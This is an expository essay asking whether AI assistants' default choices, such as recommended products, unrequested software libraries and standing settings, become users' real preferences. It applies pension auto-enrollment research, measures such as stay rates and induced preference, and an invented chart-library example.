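# How far an AI assistant's default choices become users' lasting preferences

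## Defaults, and what would show that one has become a preference

A default is the option that takes effect, or that someone suggests, when a person has not chosen. A new phone comes with a ringtone, a browser comes with a search engine, and many American jobs come with a pension contribution that starts automatically. AI assistants set far more defaults, because almost no request specifies everything the assistant has to decide. Someone may ask for a packing list without saying how long it should be, or for a chart without saying which software should draw it. The assistant then makes the choice, and people often keep what they get.

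People may keep a default because it suits them, because changing it takes effort, or because they never reconsider it. Staying because of effort, delay or inattention is usually called inertia, whether or not the person prefers the default. Someone who sees only that a person kept the default can't tell inertia from contentment. Economists have been trying to distinguish the two for about 25 years, with much of that work on workplace pensions, and it supplies most of the concepts needed to study assistants.

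### How a pension default works

Many American employers offer a retirement account, often a 401(k) plan, funded by deductions from each paycheck. Employees can choose whether to join, what share of their pay to save, and which funds to invest in. In an opt-in plan, employees save only if they sign up. Under auto-enrollment, the employer enrolls them unless they opt out. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2024) describe the usual terms in *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*. Employees who take no action save at the default contribution rate, typically between 3 and 6 percent of gross pay, but they can change the rate or leave the plan. If they don't choose a fund, their money goes into a default fund.

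Under a 3 percent default, a new hire on $50,000 a year who ignores the paperwork saves $1,500 in the first year, in a fund they may never have heard of. The same person could get the same account at an opt-in firm by filling in a form, so the two firms differ only in what happens when an employee does nothing.

Defaults in pension plans matter a great deal, even when thousands of dollars are at stake. Reuter (2024) recounts in *Plan Design and Participant Behavior in Defined Contribution Retirement Plans* that at one large health care and insurance firm, the share of employees with all their contributions in the default money market fund, a low-risk investment, rose from 6.4 to 80 percent when the firm introduced auto-enrollment. This interests economists because, on the textbook account, people who can switch easily end up with what they prefer wherever they start, so the default should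 hardly matter. Pensions are also very good for studying defaults because an employer changes the default on a known date, the people hired just before and just after are much alike, and the plan's records show what each of them did.

Savers do not always think the savings rate they keep is right for them. In a 2001 survey of one large employer's staff, Beshears and colleagues found that 68 percent felt they were saving too little and 24 percent planned to save more soon, but only 3 percent followed through.

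Some employers use neither arrangement and require an active choice, one made with nothing selected in advance. Each employee must name a contribution rate by a deadline. Because no one gets a rate by doing nothing, active choice is useful for finding out what people want as well as for running a pension plan.

### Four kinds of assistant default

Unlike a pension plan's defaults, which an employee can look up in one place, an assistant's defaults appear throughout the conversation. They differ in how visible they are and in what it takes to undo them.

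The most visible default is the option the assistant recommends first. A user asks for running shoes under $100, and the assistant names four. The first shoe is a fairly weak default, since the user still has to buy it, but if the user had no opinion about shoes, the assistant has now given them one.

An assistant also fills in details that the user didn't specify. Suppose a user asks for a short program that turns a spreadsheet into a chart, and the assistant writes one that relies on a particular software library (a package of ready-made code). The user didn't ask for that library and may not know that others exist. By the time they find out, several more programs may depend on it.

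Some assistants also act unless the user stops them. For example, an assistant with calendar access might announce that it will move Thursday's meeting to Friday and send the invitations in ten minutes unless the user objects. Silence counts as agreement, as in auto-enrollment, and if the agent can make purchases, a user who doesn't respond may end up paying for something.

These are all first offers, meaning what an assistant recommends, fills in or does first when the user has left the matter open. A standing setting differs because it stays in place across many requests. Common examples are answer length, tone and which model answers. In May 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model in ChatGPT. Paying users could keep the earlier GPT-5.3 Instant for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). The new model also asked fewer unnecessary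 follow-up questions and used less cluttered formatting on casual requests, so several smaller defaults changed too. The number of people using GPT-5.5 Instant in the fourth month would not show that they preferred it, because the old model was no longer available.

Keeping a default is weaker evidence of a preference when the user didn't know there was a choice. A user who keeps a software library without knowing that anyone picked it has shown almost nothing about their taste in libraries, whereas a shopper who buys the first shoe on a list at least saw the list.

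### Who sets them

Several parties may set an assistant's default, and the user can rarely tell which one is responsible, whereas a pension default obviously comes from the employer.

An assistant's defaults begin in training. The company that builds a model trains it on huge amounts of text, then on examples and feedback about good answers. The model picks up habits from this, including which brand or library it tends to name. Companies steer the process with written statements of intended behavior. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models, describes itself as crucial to training and as directly shaping how Claude behaves.

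OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) separates hard rules, which no user or business can override, from defaults, which it describes as the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has specified a preference. In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of a request for code that doesn't say whether the assistant should explain its work at length or just provide something that runs. OpenAI set defaults for such cases because it judged that having the model derive the answer from general principles each time would be impractical and would make its responses harder to predict.

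That version also set out what it takes to override each default. A user can override a "guideline" without mentioning it. For instance, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. Overriding stronger user-level defaults, such as truthfulness, requires an explicit instruction. OpenAI has since revised the Spec, and published a reorganized version on October 29, 2026. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the company removed most of its detailed style rules so that style would follow users' preferences more closely. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old and found that guidelines remain weak defaults that context can override.

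The business that deploys the model adds its own defaults. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within what is left. A travel company, for example, can instruct its assistant to suggest trains before flights. The traveler typically sees only the conversation and, as OpenAI acknowledges, may not know that the developer's instructions exist.

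Stored memory is the layer that makes defaults hardest to separate from preferences. Many assistants keep notes from earlier conversations, and the October 2026 Spec has a new subsection on how such notes should inform the model's view of what a person wants. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, point out that a useful preference remembered yesterday may shape today's recommendation, and that a mistaken assumption can persist in the same way. Suppose the assistant picks a library unasked and the user leaves it alone. The memory may record that the user works with that library, and the next session may then offer it as the user's own preference, though the user never chose it. A passage in the new Spec, quoted by Mowshowitz, tells the model to support a user's reflection without treating its prediction of the outcome as a decision already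 made. The passage concerns cases such as angry emails that a user might later regret sending, but the same caution would suit a memory system.

An assistant's actual defaults can also differ from its written ones. OpenAI tested its models against the Spec and found overall compliance ranging from 72 percent for GPT-4o to 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking. Observing an assistant's behavior is therefore a better way to identify its defaults than reading its written rules.

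### Four tests of rising strength

Suppose an assistant gives people a default option, and most of them still have it a year later. Four findings would each strengthen the case that they prefer it.

1. They stay. The stay rate is the share of people given a default who still have it after a stated time. A low stay rate is informative, since people went to the trouble of leaving. A high one fits anything from devotion to forgetting.
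2. They would not have stayed as faithfully with the opposite default. If people hold on to option A when they start with A, and hold on just as firmly to B when they start with B, their staying carries no information about A. If A keeps its people and B loses them, something about A is doing some of the work.
3. They pick the option in an active choice. With nothing selected in advance, inertia has nothing to hold on to.
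4. They pick it in a new setting where the default is gone. An effect of this kind is a carry-over: an earlier default influences choices in a place where it no longer applies.

One employer's pension plan illustrates the opposite-default test. The employer raised its default contribution rate from 3 to 6 percent. Beshears and colleagues report that, 15 to 24 months after hiring, 28 percent of employees under the old default were saving 3 percent, while 49 percent of those under the new default were saving 6 percent. A plausible reason for the difference is that 6 percent was the lowest rate that earned the employer's full matching contribution, the money the firm adds to what an employee saves.

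Even an active choice needs testing in a new setting, because the default's effects remain in the old one. The user's existing programs rely on the library, their colleagues have learned to read it, and picking anything else means redoing work. Those are sensible reasons to pick it again, but they may not amount to liking it. A new job with a blank computer removes many of them. If the user drops the library there, that is weaker evidence against a preference than keeping it would be for one, since they may have truly preferred it for the old work and found that the new work calls for something else.

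### The notation, and an invented case

The rest of the analysis needs only a few symbols. S(t) is the stay rate at time t. C(t) is the share of a comparison group, made up of similar people who never had the option as their default, who hold it at the same time. The default effect is the difference:

D(t) = S(t) − C(t)

For the active choice, A1 is the share who pick the option among people who earlier had it as their default, and A0 is the share who pick it among people who did not. The induced preference is the part of the preference that the default caused:

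P = A1 − A0

In this invented example, a coding assistant can draw charts with several libraries, including one called Alder. For 1,000 randomly chosen users, the assistant uses Alder unless they name another library. For another 1,000, it asks at the start which library they want. Six months later, 700 people in the first group and 300 in the second are using Alder. The company then asks everyone in both groups to choose a library for their next project from a randomly ordered list with nothing preselected. This time, 360 people in the first group and 280 in the second choose Alder.

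| Quantity | Meaning in the invented case | Value |
|---|---|---|
| S | Still using Alder, after having it as the default | 70% |
| C | Using Alder in the comparison group | 30% |
| D = S − C | Default effect | 40 points |
| A1 | Pick Alder from the open list, after having it as the default | 36% |
| A0 | Pick Alder from the open list, comparison group | 28% |
| P = A1 − A0 | Induced preference | 8 points |

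The 70 percent in the first line overstates how many users prefer Alder, because at least 340 of those 700 people picked something else when asked. Most of the remaining support does not come from the default, since 28 percent of the comparison group also pick Alder. The default added only 8 percentage points to people's preference for Alder, a fifth of what it added to their usage.

A large default effect is closer to evidence against a strong preference than evidence for one. D measures how far the default changed what people ended up with, so the larger it is, the less we can learn from the stay rate about what they want. If 70 percent of the comparison group had also ended up with Alder, D would be zero, which would mean that Alder was just as popular without the default.

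A1 has to count all 1,000 people who had Alder as their default, including the 300 who left it. If the company questioned only the 700 who stayed, it would miss many of Alder's critics, and P would be too high. If the assistant had given the comparison group a rival library, say Birch, instead of asking them a question, C would probably have been lower, and D would have combined the effects of both defaults. The opposite-default test does need a Birch group, so a company that wanted to run all the tests would need a third group of 1,000 users. If 70 percent of them stayed with Birch, the 70 percent who stayed with Alder would be much weaker evidence of a preference for Alder.

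P is also a net figure. For example, the default may have won over 120 people in a thousand and put off 40. Nor does P identify causes. Some users may have discovered that Alder is good, or become good at using it. This is learning by use, a change in beliefs or skill that comes from having used the option. A preference acquired this way is still a preference, and P is meant to measure how much of it there is.

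### Whether a kept choice already is a preference

Someone could argue from the doctrine of revealed preference that no further test is needed to show that a person prefers a default. A saver who has let the contribution go through on each of 120 paychecks has had 120 chances to stop it, and would have done so if she wanted something else. The doctrine is attractive because it takes people's conduct as a guide to their wishes and doesn't let an observer replace their preferences with ones the observer thinks are better.

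Revealed preference runs into trouble with a saver who would keep either of two opposite defaults. If her employer enrolls her automatically, she is still in the plan ten years later, but if she has to opt in, she is still out of it, even though her pay and needs are the same in both cases. Revealed preference implies that she prefers to save in the first case and prefers not to in the second. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows that if what she wants does not depend on which option is the default, her choices cannot match her wants in both cases.

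A defender can dispute the "if" by saying that the employee may have taken the default as advice from her employer, in which case it gave her information and changed what she had reason to want. Goldin and Reck doubt this for the firm they study, because employees whom the firm had not auto-enrolled did not move their contributions toward the new default rate, as they would have if they had taken it as advice. The defense looks stronger for assistants, because a recommendation is advice, and often the user asked for it. But then staying with the recommendation mostly shows that the user trusts the assistant, and that trust would have extended to whatever it recommended. The defender might also say that the employee prefers not to bother with pension forms. That is very likely true, but it doesn't show how much she wants to save.

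Ten years in a plan might well turn an indifferent saver into a convinced one, since a preference has had time to form. But the length of time does not show that one has formed. If it has, she should pick the plan in an active choice more often than similar people who never had it as their default, and P will show the difference.

Goldin and Reck replace the revealed-preference assumption with a weaker one, which they call the consistency principle. It holds that a choice reveals a preference only if the person would have made it under either default. Nobody makes the same choice under both defaults, so they look at people who went against the one they had. Someone who leaves a plan after automatic enrollment would presumably have stayed out under opt-in too.

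In their opening example, a company wants to use its customers' data. Suppose 40 percent give permission when they have to opt in, and 65 percent when they have to opt out. The 40 percent who opted in went against their default, so they want to share. Under the other policy, 35 percent opted out, so they want privacy. Among these 75 percent of customers, the share in favor of sharing is 40/75, or about 53 percent. The remaining 25 percent accept whichever default the company sets, so their choices don't show whether they want to share.

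The same arithmetic applies to the pension records of the health care and insurance firm, where 49.1 percent of employees joined under opt-in and 85.9 percent under auto-enrollment. There, 63.2 percent would make the same choice under either rule, and 77.7 percent of those prefer to be in the plan. The other 36.8 percent follow the default, like the saver above. Depending on how many of them want to be in the plan, the share of the whole workforce that prefers enrolling could be anywhere from 49.1 to 85.9 percent. Choices alone cannot narrow that range, so Goldin and Reck add assumptions. If employees of the same pay, age, sex and race have the same preferences whether or not defaults sway them, about 75 percent of the workforce wants to enroll. If people follow the default when the decision matters too little to them to be worth the effort, the figure is about 69 percent for the whole workforce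 and 56 percent for the employees swayed by defaults.

These results depend on conditions that may not hold for assistants. The groups under the two defaults have to be comparable, and making an option the default must not drive anyone away from it. An assistant's recommendation might do that, because a user who suspects an advertisement may skip the first product on the list. In the pension data, dropping this second condition reduces the lower bound from 49.1 to 35 percent. The consistency principle also fails when people make the same mistake under both defaults. A saver who can never resist spending today's money will stay out of the plan either way, and the method will count this as a preference for staying out.

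A rival school would say that the whole search is misconceived, because on many questions people have no existing preference to find and construct one when asked. On this view, asking people what they prefer already affects their preference. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) applies this view to AI and collects substantial evidence for it. People favor a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. They express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. After choosing, they often come to value the chosen option more, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain.

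According to this school, the saver who would keep either default had no view on saving, and neither default required her to form one. Goldin and Reck leave room for this position. If people whose choices change with the default have no preference that ought to count, then the analysis should stop at the 77.7 percent among the consistent employees, and there is no hidden figure for the rest. This seems right about some savers but not all. An employee who says in a survey that she saves too little has a view on saving, even if she then does nothing about it.

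The constructed view changes what an active choice can show, because A0 then records what people come up with when asked in a certain way, rather than what they wanted all along. The difference P is less affected than either of its parts, because both groups answer the same question in the same format and only one of them had the default beforehand. But the format could interact with the exposure. People who have used Alder for six months may recognize the name on a list and tick it, yet rate it no higher than anyone else does. A researcher who found a difference of 8 points with a list and none with ratings would have learned that the default created familiarity, and perhaps not much more.

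## How long savers stay with a default contribution rate or fund

Research on how long pension defaults last goes back to a study of the health care and insurance company discussed above, which auto-enrolled new employees at 3 percent of pay. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) compared these employees with earlier hires, who had to opt in. Beshears and colleagues report that between 3 and 15 months after hiring, 86 percent of the auto-enrolled employees were in the plan, against 37 percent of the earlier hires. The journal version (2001) attributes employees' staying with the default to inertia and to their taking it as investment advice.

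A snapshot from the first 15 months can't show whether the effect lasts. At a chemicals company that made the same change, researchers followed both groups over time. Participation among auto-enrolled workers rose sharply in the second month and then stayed almost flat, at 94 percent after three months and 97 percent after two years. Among earlier hires, it kept climbing, from 59 percent at three months to 70 percent after one year and 75 percent after two. (These figures count anyone who has ever been in the plan, so they can't fall when someone leaves.) At other large employers that Beshears and colleagues studied, auto-enrollment raised participation by 50 to 67 percentage points at six months, but by only 31 to 34 points at three years.

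### Leaving and catching up

A default effect can shrink because people who had the option as their default leave it, which lowers the stay rate S, or because people who never had it as their default choose it unprompted, which raises the comparison share C. Later records from Madrian and Shea's company contain a clear case of each. The figures below come from the review of earlier research in *Automatic Enrollment with a 12% Default Contribution Rate* (Beshears, Guo and colleagues, 2023).

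| Outcome | Months since hiring | Auto-enrolled (S) | Hired earlier (C) | Default effect (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the plan | 4 | 87% | 31% | 56 points |
| In the plan | 12 | 85% | 40% | 45 points |
| In the plan | 27 | 86% | 53% | 33 points |
| Saving exactly 3% | 3–5 | 72% | 4% | 68 points |
| Saving exactly 3% | 12–17 | 55% | 3% | 52 points |
| Saving exactly 3% | 24–26 | 41% | 5% | 36 points |

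On balance, hardly any auto-enrolled employees left the plan. The gap in participation narrowed because earlier hires kept joining. This is probably also why Goldin and Reck's opt-in figure is higher than 37 percent, since they seem to have looked at earlier hires who had been there longer. The gap at the 3 percent rate, by contrast, narrowed because employees who had 3 percent as their default moved away from it, while those who joined on their own almost never picked it.

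When employees join a plan without being auto-enrolled, they show that being in it suits them, so auto-enrolment mostly brought forward something employees would have done anyway. They showed no similar preference for the 3 percent default contribution rate. Four in ten auto-enrolled employees still had that rate after two years, but only one in twenty of their colleagues had chosen it, so most of those who kept it probably did so only because it was the default.

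In the same records, 25 percent of earlier hires were saving more than 3 percent in the first few months, compared with 14 percent of the auto-enrolled, so the default held some people below the rate they would otherwise have chosen. A year later this effect had disappeared, and after two years the shares were 44 and 45 percent. By then, the default mainly affected people who might not have been saving at all without it. The effect lasted longer at an office equipment company with a 2 percent default, where 53 percent of earlier hires were saving more than 2 percent after about three and a half years, compared with 44 percent of the auto-enrolled.

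Savers leave default contribution rates quickly at first and more slowly later. Among federal civilian workers, 40 percent of those automatically enrolled had the 3 percent default in their first months, 33 percent at 5 to 16 months and 22 percent at around four years. Among the US Army's civilian employees, the share fell from 41 percent late in the first year to 27 percent near the end of the fourth. At the office equipment company, a larger share, 46 percent, still had the 2 percent default at 42 to 47 months. At the longest horizon, between 5 and 11 percent of the comparison group in each case had the same rate, so the default effects were 16, 22 and 35 percentage points, respectively. These figures cover only people who still worked for the employer, so the later ones describe a smaller and more settled group.

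### Three years of catching up

The exact contribution rate is a poor guide to how much money people end up with, since a late starter can save faster. In *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, Choukhmane (2025) used data from more than 100 American plans and a representative panel of British workers to measure how auto-enrollment affects savings over different horizons. At 12 months, he found the familiar large gains in participation and contributions. At 36 months, the average increase in savings was modest, although auto-enrollment still made savings considerably less unequal.

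An earlier draft, Choukhmane (2019), describes in detail how the gap closes. It covers 34 American firms that moved from opt-in to auto-enrollment at a 3 percent default and matched half of what employees saved, up to 6 percent of pay. Choukhmane divided each employee's total contributions since being hired by their annual salary. After one year, the median was zero for employees hired under opt-in and about 3 percent for those auto-enrolled. After three years, the medians were about the same.

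An employee who keeps the 3 percent default for three years saves a total of 9 percent of a year's salary. A colleague who saves nothing in the first year can catch up by saving 4.5 percent in each of the next two. Since the employer matches contributions up to 6 percent, the colleague also gets about the same total match. Starting late therefore costs fairly little for someone who does start, and Choukhmane's model can explain the inertia with a switching cost of only about $250.

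To catch up, the opt-in group has to save more each year than the auto-enrolled group for a while. Choukhmane's *Online Appendix for Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* shows this happening even in plans that combined a 3 percent default with automatic annual increases. Auto-enrolled workers had the higher contribution rate across 54 percent of the distribution in the first year, but only 41 percent in the third.

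At the 25th percentile of total contributions, workers who were not auto-enrolled had still not caught up after three years. This is why auto-enrollment reduces inequality even when it adds little to the average. The default changed when a typical worker started saving, but for workers near the bottom it changed whether they saved much at all, at least over three years. A researcher who looked only at the median would conclude that the default's effect had worn off and would miss the workers it affected most.

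These comparisons follow people who stayed with one employer for the full three years. Many employees don't.

### What auto-enrollment adds to saving in the long run

In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) included employees who later left their firms. They studied nine firms that introduced auto-enrollment, automatic increases in contributions, or both, and compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Depending on the firm and the group, between 43 and 90 percent of employees had left within five years.

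To compare someone who stayed for eight months with someone who stayed for ten years, Choi and colleagues converted each person's savings into a single steady contribution rate. They first built up a hypothetical balance month by month:

b(t) = 1.05^(1/12) × b(t−1) + c(t) × (1 + m(t)v) / 12

Here b is the balance as a share of annual salary, c is the employee's contribution rate, m is the employer's matching rate, and v is the share of the employer's money that the employee can keep after leaving the job. The 1.05 reflects an assumed 5 percent annual return for everyone, so that stock market swings don't affect the comparison. Choi and colleagues then subtracted cash withdrawals and calculated the constant contribution rate that would have produced the remaining balance with no match and no withdrawals.

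Suppose an employee saves 3 percent and the employer matches it in full. If she keeps everything, her equivalent rate is 6 percent. If she leaves before she is entitled to the employer's money, it is 3 percent. If she then cashes out half of her account, it is 1.5 percent. She behaves the same way while in the plan in all three cases.

Four of the nine firms introduced auto-enrollment alone. At those firms, the estimated effect falls as the calculation includes more of what happens after the first year.

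| What the estimate takes into account | Rise in saving, as a share of income |
|---|---|
| First-year behavior, projected forward | 2.20% |
| Contribution choices over five years | 1.84% |
| Employer money forfeited on leaving | 1.48% |
| Cash withdrawals | 0.62% |

The lasting rise in saving is about 0.6 percent of income, roughly a fifth of what the comparison employees were saving. This estimate assumes that people who leave their firm join a similar plan and behave there as they did before, although they may well save differently after a job change. The effect varied across the four firms, from almost nothing to 1.4 percent of income. It was smallest at the firm with the highest default, 5 percent, mainly because its employees were already keen savers.

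Only part of the drop from 2.20 to 0.62 is evidence that the default wears off. The first step alone, 0.36 points (less than a quarter of the decline), reflects people's contribution choices after the first year, including those of employees who left the default and comparison employees who caught up. Another 0.36 points is employer money that people forfeited because they left their jobs before they had stayed long enough to keep the match under vesting rules. An employee who was happy with the default contribution rate and never changed it could still lose this money by leaving the job to move to another city.

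Cash withdrawals account for the other 0.86 points and are harder to classify. On average, 42 percent of balances went out as cash when people left their jobs. Some of those people had no choice, because at the time employers could close accounts of less than $1,000 and send the former employee a check. More than 90 percent of the money in such accounts left the retirement system. Auto-enrollment creates many small accounts, which explains much of why the auto-enrolled lost a larger share of their savings. At a given balance, the two groups usually cashed out at similar rates.

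People who cash out larger accounts do so by choice, and those under 59½ usually pay a 10 percent penalty on top of income tax. Even so, about 35 percent of the money in accounts of $10,000 to $20,000 was cashed out. This is weak evidence that saving by default had not turned into a firm wish to save for retirement. Someone between jobs may badly want to save and still need the money for rent. Cash-outs therefore belong in an estimate of retirement wealth, but not in the stay rate.

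Choi and colleagues also found that people revisit their contribution rates more often than the word "inertia" suggests. At the four auto-enrollment firms, about half of those still employed after five years had changed their rate at least twice since their fourth month, and about a third had changed it at least three times. This was true with and without auto-enrollment. Even so, someone who still has the default rate after five years may never have looked at it.

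### Automatic increases

Some plans also raise the contribution rate by one percent of pay each year unless the employee objects, so each increase is a new default. In 21 such plans, Choi and colleagues found that on average 43 percent of employees took the increase on the first date, 36 percent on the second and 29 percent on the third.

These figures were surprising because an earlier study had put enrollment in such programs at about 85 percent. That study mostly counted people who had not opted out before their first increase was due, whereas Choi and colleagues checked whether the contribution rate actually went up. Some people in their sample were already saving at or above the plan's ceiling, so they had no increase to accept. Without them, acceptance still fell, from 54 to 48 to 39 percent.

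Acceptance on the first date also varied widely, from 14 percent at one firm to 87 percent at another. In plans run by Vanguard, a large investment company, it barely fell over time, from 63 percent after one and two years to 60 percent after three. Choi and colleagues suggest that employees in their sample may have been more aware of each date than those at Vanguard. Vanguard employees who change their contribution rate see their previous choice about automatic increases already selected. If that explains the difference, a small detail of the website can affect how long the same default appears to last.

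Most savers could accept automatic increases without saving much more as a result. Contribution rates at the firms with automatic increases rose only slightly faster than those of comparison employees, many of whom raised their rates on their own. Where a firm added the increases to existing auto-enrollment, the lasting gain was 0.2 percent of income, and only 0.9 percent even after Choi and colleagues adjusted acceptance upward to match Vanguard's.

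### How far the default is from what people want

Most of the plans described so far had low default rates, which a person can put up with for a long time. In 2006, by contrast, a British company began enrolling new employees at 12 percent of pay. It added nothing to the first 12 percent that an employee saved, but matched the next 6 percent in full. Employees who wanted the company's money had to save more than 12 percent, and those who didn't want to save that much had no reason to go as high as 12.

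Beshears, Guo and colleagues followed 671 of these employees for a year. After three months, 35 percent had never opted out of the default rate, and after twelve months 25 percent had not. The same paper reviews plans with a 3 percent default and gives six comparable figures: 33, 41, 42, 55, 65 and 71 percent. Several of these figures combine employees with very different lengths of time since hiring. The 71 percent, for instance, includes people anywhere from their first month to almost two years after hiring. The figures with the narrowest ranges are 41 percent at 7 to 12 months and 55 percent at 12 to 17 months, which suggests that the 12 percent default kept about half as many people as a 3 percent default does.

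Employees who left the default tended to move far from it. About three-quarters of them chose a lower rate, and 31 percent of all employees chose 4 percent, normally the lowest rate the plan allowed. Another 10 percent chose 18 percent, where they got the full match. Very few chose 11 or 13 percent. This is what one would expect if people put up with a default until it is far enough from the rate they want, and then move all the way to that rate.

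One company's results are not conclusive, especially since it had no comparison group hired under opt-in. Its employees may have been quicker to act than others. Better evidence comes from Choukhmane, who studied 101 American plans that raised an existing default and compared employees hired before and after the change. When the default rose by three percentage points, participation fell by 1.7 points, and the share of employees saving something, but less than the old default, rose by 3.4 points. Someone who would like to save 1 percent may accept a 3 percent default but switch away from a 6 percent one. Still, average contributions rose by about 1.5 percent of pay, so most of those affected evidently did not switch away from the higher rate.

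A higher default can also be closer to what people want. It probably was at the chemicals company, where more people stayed at the default after it rose from 3 to 6 percent. But the distance between the default and the rate people want doesn't fully explain how long they stay. At the office equipment company, employees had to save 6 percent to get the full match, yet nearly half of those enrolled automatically were still saving 2 percent after more than three years.

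The 12 percent default suited almost nobody, but 25 percent of employees stayed at it for a year. Their salaries were about a third lower than the pattern among other employees would predict for people who wanted such a high rate, so they may have been the least able to afford it. Beshears, Guo and colleagues found evidence that 12 percent was no closer to what lower-paid employees wanted. When lower-paid employees opted out, they moved an average of 6.9 points away from 12 percent, compared with 6.0 for higher-paid employees. Lower-paid employees seem to have had more difficulty leaving the default, because of procrastination or unfamiliarity with financial decisions, although the researchers don't rule out other explanations.

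In *Opt-in or Opt-out?*, Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter studied the automatic enrollment of low-income employees in Germany's public pension system. Most of them actively opted out, but participation was still 23 percentage points higher than it would have been without the default. The effect was stronger among people who didn't know whether they were enrolled. So a low stay rate is good evidence that many people dislike a default, but it doesn't show that those who remain have chosen it.

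### Default funds

At first, people are even more likely to keep a default fund than a default rate. At Madrian and Shea's company, 89 percent of auto-enrolled plan members had everything in the default money market fund after 3 to 5 months, 74 percent after 12 to 17 months and 50 percent after about two years. Among members who had joined under opt-in, the share was never above 8 percent. The 50 percent figure covers only plan members, who made up 86 percent of employees. As a share of all employees, it is about 43 percent, almost the same as the 41 percent who still had the default rate at that point.

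Few of these savers would have picked a money market fund if they had thought about it. Such funds hold no shares, and the usual advice is to keep a good part of long-term retirement savings in shares. In *What Drives Investors' Portfolio Choices?*, Choukhmane and Tim de Silva (2026) used changes in default funds to estimate that 94 percent of investors would prefer to own some shares if nothing got in the way of choosing. If that is roughly right, a large share of the savers who stayed in money market funds would have preferred something else.

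Savers may also keep the default fund because they have no reason to deal with the plan. When the chemicals company raised its default contribution rate from 3 to 6 percent, the share of members with everything in the default fund rose from 26 to 40 percent at 15 to 24 months, although the fund was still a money market fund. This may be because fewer people needed to change their contribution rate, so fewer came across the choice of funds.

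### Sweden's two nudges

The longest record of default funds comes from Sweden, where part of every worker's pension contribution goes into an individual account that the worker can invest. When this Premium Pension Plan started in 2000, it offered several hundred funds and a default fund for people who didn't choose. The government also ran a large advertising campaign urging people to choose their own portfolios instead. About two-thirds of savers did so in that first round. Within a few years, after the campaign had faded, more than nine in ten new savers ended up in the default fund.

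Cronqvist, Thaler and Yu (2018), in *When Nudges Are Forever*, followed 7.3 million savers for up to 16 years, from 2000 to 2016. Roughly a quarter of those who started in the default fund later chose their own funds, while only about 3 percent of those who started with their own choice later moved to the default fund.

Swedish savers tended to stay with whatever they had at the start. About three-quarters of those in the default fund stayed for 16 years, through a financial crisis and with hundreds of alternatives available. But people who had followed the opposite advice were at least as likely to stay with their initial choice, so the default fund fails the opposite-default test, and its high retention is not a sign of anything special about it.

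The Swedish comparison isn't a clean test because nobody assigned people to the two groups at random. Those who responded to the campaign were presumably more interested in investing, or more confident about it, than those who ignored it, which could explain why so few of them moved to the default fund. The 3 percent figure therefore doesn't prove that people prefer a portfolio of their own.

### Why a fund can outlast a contribution rate

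Savers notice a contribution rate much more easily than a fund. Every payslip shows the contribution, and an employee who is short of money at the end of the month has a reason to change the rate. The choice of fund doesn't affect take-home pay. Its effects appear on a statement that many people don't read, mixed with market movements, and a poor choice may not become obvious for decades. Most people also have some idea of how much they can afford to save, but far fewer could say what proportion of their savings should be in bonds.

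At the British company with the 12 percent default, 66 percent of employees had never left the default fund after a year, but only 25 percent had never left the default rate. Forty-eight percent of all employees had changed their rate and kept the fund, while only 7 percent had changed their fund and kept the rate. Those who changed only their rate were plainly able to deal with the pension plan, so general apathy can't explain why they kept the fund.

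Visibility may be only part of the explanation. The 12 percent rate was a bad fit for almost everyone, while the default fund was a sensible mix of bonds and shares. Beshears, Guo and colleagues note that many employees may have kept the fund because it was close to what they needed, or because they trusted the employer's judgment on a subject they knew little about. Separating these explanations would require a plan with a good default rate and a bad default fund, or the reverse, and a comparison group for each.

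An AI assistant's defaults also differ in visibility. Users see the default answer length in every reply, so it resembles a contribution rate, while a default software library is less visible, more like a pension fund. If users behave like pension savers, they will keep the default library more often than the default answer length.

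## What savers do once the default is gone

A worker who changes jobs leaves the old pension default behind. If years of automatic saving have made her want to save, she should be more eager than other new hires to join the next employer's plan. Researchers have rarely been able to check this because an employer's records stop when an employee leaves. The few results conflict. British workers saved less in their next job after auto-enrollment. Employees in Afghanistan were more willing to save after a trial that enrolled them by default. Danish workers mostly saved whatever their new employer paid in for them.

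### British job changers

A 2008 British law required employers to auto-enroll their staff in a workplace pension. By default, at least 1 percent of pay came from the employee and another 1 percent from the employer. The government phased the rule in between 2012 and 2017, starting with the largest employers, so for several years people were moving from firms that had to auto-enroll to smaller firms that didn't have to yet.

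Choukhmane used these job moves in the 2019 draft. Suppose a firm with 40 employees hires two people in 2014, one from a supermarket chain that already had to auto-enroll its staff and one from a small workshop that did not. Both have to opt in to save through the new firm. If auto-enrollment creates a lasting wish to save, the supermarket hire should be more likely to sign up.

The data come from a survey that follows 1 percent of British workers from job to job. Between 2006 and 2016, it recorded 107,795 job changers in their first year with a new employer. People who leave large firms may differ from people who leave small ones regardless of pension rules, so Choukhmane used moves from before 2012 to estimate that difference and remove it. The estimates also adjust for age, sex, pay and time in each job.

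Workers whose last employer had to auto-enroll them were 12.6 percentage points less likely to join the new plan than other new hires at the same firm, and their contributions were lower by 0.35 percent of pay. The standard error on the first figure is 6.1 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a drop of less than 1 point to almost 25. This is fair evidence that participation fell, but it gives almost no indication of how much.

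As a check, Choukhmane repeated the analysis as if the rollout had begun in each year from 2005 to 2011. The estimated effects on participation were all within 6.4 percentage points of zero, and none was significant at the 5 percent level. The results for contributions are a little less reassuring, because a false start in 2010 produced a drop of 0.39 percent of pay, slightly larger than the drop from the real rollout, though less precisely estimated.

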